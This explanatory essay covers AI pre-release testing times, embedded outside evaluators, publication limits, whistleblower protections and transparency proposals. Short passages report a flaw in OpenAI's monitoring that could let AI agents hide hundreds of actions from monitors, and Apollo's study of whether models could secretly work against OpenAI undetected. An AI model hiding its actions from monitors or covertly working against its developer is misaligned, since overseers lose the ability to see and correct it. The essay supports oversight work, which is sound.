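Evaluators have often had about a week to test a new model before its release. The blogger miclchen collected published figures on testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with the help of an AI model, and checked some of them by hand.

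| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | 8 days |

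Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests of this kind. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release. The list leaves out the many models with no published testing time, so it may not represent the whole industry.

A week may be enough to run existing tests but is often too short to design new ones. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken much longer to develop.

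Tests just before release also come too late to warn anyone about internal use. An evaluator who received Heron a week before the software firms did would first see it 12 weeks after employees began using it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried to avoid this problem by examining the models companies were using at the time, whether or not they planned to release them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning.

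### Evaluators inside the company

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. The two researchers could read internal code and talk to some staff, but someone accompanied them on site and their computers never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

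Amodei promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised to match him. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

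On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

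OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

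In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. This seems right, since OpenAI gives each group only some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what the evaluation needs. An evaluator with an employee's access could investigate something unexpected without first negotiating for more access.

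### What evaluators may publish

The terms for publication vary a good deal, even for the same evaluator.

| Work in 2026 | What the company can remove | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, February to March | Non-public evidence, but not conclusions | Whether the missing evidence mattered |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Sensitive details, from what was already only a broad summary | Nothing about particular cuts |
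| METR on the speed of Anthropic's research, August to October | Anything | That cuts occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | That it considers a cut unjustified |
| Apollo inside OpenAI, from November | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |

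METR's study of Anthropic's research shows how much a company can remove from an auditor's report. According to Infobae, METR submitted about 100 pages, based partly on about 15 interviews. Infobae also reports METR's concession that, after Anthropic's cuts, readers have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is serious, because the most useful evidence about the speed of AI research may also be the most useful to a rival. However, readers can't tell how many of the cuts that reason justifies.

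METR could still publish an unwelcome conclusion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had found that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Legislators who couldn't see the evidence at least learned that a well-informed outsider disagreed with the company.

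Evaluators' findings can take months to reach the public. METR published its study of four companies about two months after the assessment ended, and the summary of the OpenAI pilot appeared after 72 days, but METR's study of Anthropic's research came out a week after the work finished. A delay is reasonable while a company repairs a weakness in its monitoring, but forecasters need news of a sudden acceleration much sooner.

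### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and it will pay Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

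Even an evaluator that takes no money from an AI company depends on it for access. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, an AI company can choose its examiners and send them away after a critical report, so they have a reason to avoid offending it.

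A public body could pay evaluators from a tax on developers and assign them to companies. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but a government that wanted to protect a favoured company could assign it weak evaluators.

### OpenAI's agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Employees may also notice a problem months before an evaluator arrives, but they risk their jobs and sometimes a great deal of money if they speak up.

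In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Within days the company told former employees it was releasing them from the promise, except where OpenAI had made the same promise in return. Those released could criticise OpenAI but still had to keep its confidential information secret. For example, a former employee could call the company careless but might breach her contract by publishing test results as proof.

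Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, addressed this problem in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them involved no lawbreaking.

The letter asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. It also asked companies not to punish anyone who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. This last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide for herself when the other routes had failed, and she might be wrong about the risk.

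### What whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also overrides contracts that would prevent these disclosures. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must make the disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or over the problem. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

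The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect a much wider group, including contractors and former staff. They also protect an employee who goes to the press if she has reported the breach and the authorities haven't acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. The rules mostly rely on national courts in Europe, so they may be of little use to someone whose employer is in San Francisco.

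In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report lawbreaking, security failures that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger.

The table applies the three sets of rules to Heron's makers. It assumes that the employee honestly and reasonably believes what she reports.

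| What the employee does | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher tells federal officials that Heron could cause a catastrophe | Protects her | Protect her only if she reports a breach of EU law to a European authority | Would protect her if the company had failed to respond properly |
| A sales engineer makes the same report | Doesn't protect him | Same as for the researcher | Would protect him on the same condition |
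| A safety researcher tells federal officials that Heron helps gangs attack hospitals, a danger too small to count as catastrophic | Doesn't protect her unless the company broke the Act | Same as above | Would protect her on the same condition |
| Either of them tells a journalist | Doesn't protect them | Protect them as a last resort or in imminent danger, if EU law is involved | Wouldn't protect them |

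Other laws fill some of the gaps. An older California law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency, and the federal trade-secret law protects confidential reports of lawbreaking to officials and lawyers. But an employee who gives a journalist confidential information about a danger that breaks no law would probably breach their contract. Some of the people who told Axios about unreleased models in November may have taken this risk.

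SB 53 also leaves outside evaluators off the list of people to whom employees may report. This gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders don't have enough evidence to judge who is right.

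Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, could weaken the new evaluations. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets it publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, but that doesn't help if employees are too afraid to talk to Apollo.

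A law could protect employees who report to approved evaluators. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the company would lose little. Employees could describe a danger to someone able to understand it without first deciding whether anything illegal had happened.

### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Companies can also publish more of their research themselves. On 22 November OpenAI released the log-perplexity scores that Pachocki wanted to use as a common measure of progress. The scores measure how well a model predicts samples of OpenAI's own code, and lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that leading developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets.

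The release is useful to forecasters because it shows the trend inside the company. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. A model would score in that range if it always gave the correct fragment of text a probability of about 50%. But he doesn't know what those abilities will be, so a hospital would learn that something was coming but not whether it should repair its software.

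Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into fragments differently. Suppose Heron divides a page into 250 fragments and averages 0.8 per fragment, while a rival divides it into 200 longer ones and averages 1.0. Both totals come to 200, so the two models have predicted the page equally well, even though Heron's lower score looks better. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested measuring the average for each byte of text instead, which would solve this problem. Companies would still need to test their models on the same text and make sure that no model had trained on it.

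Pachocki also wanted developers to agree on a score that none of them would exceed until they were better able to monitor AI. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). A limit based only on this score would miss progress from later stages of training.

Nathan Calvin, quoted by Zvi, argues that OpenAI's release proves such scores can't be very sensitive and that Anthropic should publish its own. The release is good evidence that a company can survive disclosing them, although OpenAI said they would help competitors. The scores show how quickly the models are improving without revealing the methods used to improve them. However, OpenAI published them voluntarily and can stop at any time.

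### Three proposals for open research

AI 2040, a scenario with accompanying policy proposals, goes much further. It imagines a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and check each other's compliance. All its proposals keep model weights secure, let the public go on using advanced models, and let both governments see how data centres use their computing power. They differ in how much other information is disclosed.

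Under a proposal called total research transparency, companies would train models and run experiments only in special research data centres, and customers would use finished models in separate ones. The research centres would keep weights, some training data and a few other secrets in a database that no person can read. Everything else, including code and the models' written reasoning, would go into a second database, and anyone could ask for material from it.

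All information leaving a research centre passes through one connection, which is limited to about one megabyte a second so that nobody can quickly smuggle out the weights. People bid for space on the connection, and a public archive keeps a copy of everything they send. Anyone can also rent chips inside the centre and experiment on unfinished models. If Heron's makers found a better training method there, researchers at a university in Brazil could read about it almost immediately.

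Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a secure boundary with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors write reports on the models' capabilities and safety, and both sides approve what the public may read. Model weights go to the data centres that serve customers. Researchers can also go home, so what they remember leaves the boundary with them.

Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and can't leave or send messages out. Only the model weights move to other data centres. This protects methods best, but people outside must trust the auditors almost completely.

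The proposals include rough guesses that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The people who made these guesses say they aren't security experts. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress consists of better training data, much of which would stay secret. The figure for filtered transparency is so high mainly because people can memorise a method.

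RAND cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, or 4.5 times in three years. At that rate, a secret project that obtained a share *f* of the progress could do 2^(4.5*f*) times as much with its chips after three years.

| Proposal | Share that leaks | Gain for a secret project after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 8 times |
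| Filtered transparency | 47% | 4 times |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 1.5 times |

On these assumptions, choosing total rather than filtered transparency helps a secret project about as much as doubling its chips. The real gains would probably be smaller, because the deal would also limit how fast companies develop new methods. The estimates don't account for how quickly methods would leak, and a method that leaks after two years is much less useful than one that leaks within a week.

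### Is poor regulation the greater danger?

AI 2040 recommends total research transparency on the grounds that poor regulation is a greater danger than covert projects. If only companies and a few officials can see the research, the officials have to rely on the companies' own experts to regulate those companies. Publication would let academics, judges and rival companies find mistakes in the evidence that a model is safe. It would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model with hidden loyalties.

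Recent experience gives this argument some support. Anthropic's public risk report made its research look less accelerated than METR's evidence suggested, and the two researchers at OpenAI found weaknesses that OpenAI's own staff had missed. But METR and Redwood made these discoveries through confidential access, so the discoveries also support filtered transparency. Charnock and colleagues prefer a similar compromise.

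Publishing more doesn't guarantee better rules. Governments can be slow to act on public evidence, as they were with tobacco. A regulator that ignored METR's warnings might also ignore a public archive, although voters and courts would find it easier to challenge that decision.

The danger from a covert project depends largely on its chips. If the leader kept advancing, a group with a hundredth of its computing power would still be far behind after an eightfold gain. But a government that had hidden a large data centre might catch up. Satellite images make very large sites hard to hide, but not small ones. Total research transparency is therefore safer if inspectors can first find nearly all the chips.

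Publishing everything could increase the total risk even if poor regulation is the greater danger. Suppose filtered transparency leaves a 20% chance of disaster from poor regulation and a 5% chance from a covert project. If total transparency cut the first to 16% but raised the second to 10%, the combined risk would rise from 25% to 26%, assuming the two disasters couldn't both happen. The better policy depends on how much publication changes each risk, which nobody has measured.

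These percentages leave out some costs. If companies had to publish every result, they might avoid safety experiments that could embarrass them. Leading developers and parts of the American government would probably resist the plan, since it would give their methods to rivals. But companies would have less reason to race for new methods that they couldn't keep to themselves.

That last benefit depends on everyone taking part. If Heron's makers published all their methods today, their rivals could copy them while keeping their own secret. An enforceable agreement between the United States and China would make the case for total research transparency much stronger. Until then, a company can give evaluators more freedom to publish, protect employees who talk to them and release figures like OpenAI's without giving away its training methods.
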